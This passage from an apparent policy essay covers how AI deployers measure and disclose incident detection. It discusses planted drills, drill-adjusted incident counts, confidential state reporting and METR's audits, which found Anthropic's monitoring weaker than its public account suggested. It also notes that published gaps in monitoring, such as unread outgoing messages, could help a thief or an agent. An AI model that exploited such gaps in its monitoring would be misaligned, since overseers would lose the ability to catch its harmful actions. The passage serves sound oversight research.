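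The overall drill result also depends on which drills the shop chose. If it had planted its 60 drills in proportion to its actions, about 51 would have been wrong addresses and two would have been leaked messages. With the same monitoring, it would have expected to notice about 99% of them within a day instead of 90%. A deployer that publishes one drill figure for all its actions can improve that figure just by changing the mix of drills.

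Staff noticed 90% of drills within a day, but outsiders were the first to notice four of the twelve real incidents. The drills may be easier to detect than real incidents, though twelve incidents are too few to prove it. The shop should turn the four that outsiders noticed first into drills for the next quarter.

A small business couldn't produce all of this. Figures 3, 4 and 8 would be a good start, because they require only a list of planted errors, a record of who noticed each real error, and an afternoon spent testing a backup.

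### The dispute over publication

Publication would let customers compare deployers and ask why one takes a day to notice an incident when another takes an hour. It can also help other companies find their own incidents. Hugging Face's public statement led to one from OpenAI, which in turn led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins. A confidential filing would probably not have led to that discovery, or at least not within a week.

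The most serious objection to publishing incident totals is that it makes companies with better monitoring look worse. Suppose two deployers each have 100 harmful incidents in a year. The first finds 80 and the second finds 20. A newspaper that compared the published totals would call the first company four times as dangerous, and its managers might decide to spend less on monitoring.

Drill results can correct much of this. If the first company also notices 80% of its drills and the second notices 20%, a reader can divide the incidents found by the share of drills noticed:

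80 ÷ 0.8 = 100, and 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100

The two companies are equally prone to incidents, but the first is much better at finding them. The estimate depends on the quality of the drills, and easy drills would make a company seem to have fewer incidents than it has. Still, nobody should publish or compare incident counts without including drill results.

Some figures would help attackers more than others if published. Restore times are of little use to someone who wants to steal data. Knowing that half of outgoing messages go unread would help a thief a great deal, and perhaps also an agent that can search the web. Without that figure, though, the shop's 92% would mislead people. A deployer could publish the breakdown once it has fixed the gap, and until then show it only to someone outside the company who has promised to keep it secret.

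Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and state laws let them keep much of what they report from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's confidential portal, where developers and members of the public can report incidents. The public can't get these reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though trade secrets may be removed, according to CalMatters (2025). New York also exempts its reports from records requests. California must produce an anonymized summary every year from 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028.

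Confidential filing should make companies less afraid to report. It does little to help customers choose between companies, because a summary that doesn't name companies can't show which ones were slow. The authority also still depends on what each company has noticed and chosen to write down.

### What an outside auditor can add

An auditor can see the figures that a deployer has good reason to withhold, and then tell the public whether the published ones give a fair picture. METR has tried this in a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A deployer's auditor could write a similar statement, but the shop's auditor would have to add that coverage of the most harmful actions was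 much lower than the published total.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, with access to non-public material. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. When METR (2026) published an updated review, it expected Anthropic to change the public report, so the audit seems to have led to corrections.

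METR's *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

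This is good evidence that a public account can make a company look better than it is, even when the company publishes far more than most. METR didn't accuse Anthropic of inventing figures, but a report can mislead by omission even if every number is correct. The review covers one company, which agreed to be examined, so it can't show how common the problem is. Deployers that refuse an audit may well have more to hide, though some will refuse because they don't want to pay for one.

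A company usually decides what its auditor may see. The agreement for the outside investigation of the July attack, for example, did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. An auditor who relies on the company for future contracts may also soften the conclusions. The company can reduce both problems by letting the auditor choose the drills, search old alerts and publish the findings without the company's approval.

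Deployers should probably report different figures to different audiences. The public should get the results of drills and restore tests, the number of incidents, and who noticed them. Auditors should also get the coverage of each class of action, the unread alerts, and the full timeline of every incident. Regulators should get the timelines of serious incidents, with separate entries for onset, first alert and recognition, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't show how long discovery took.
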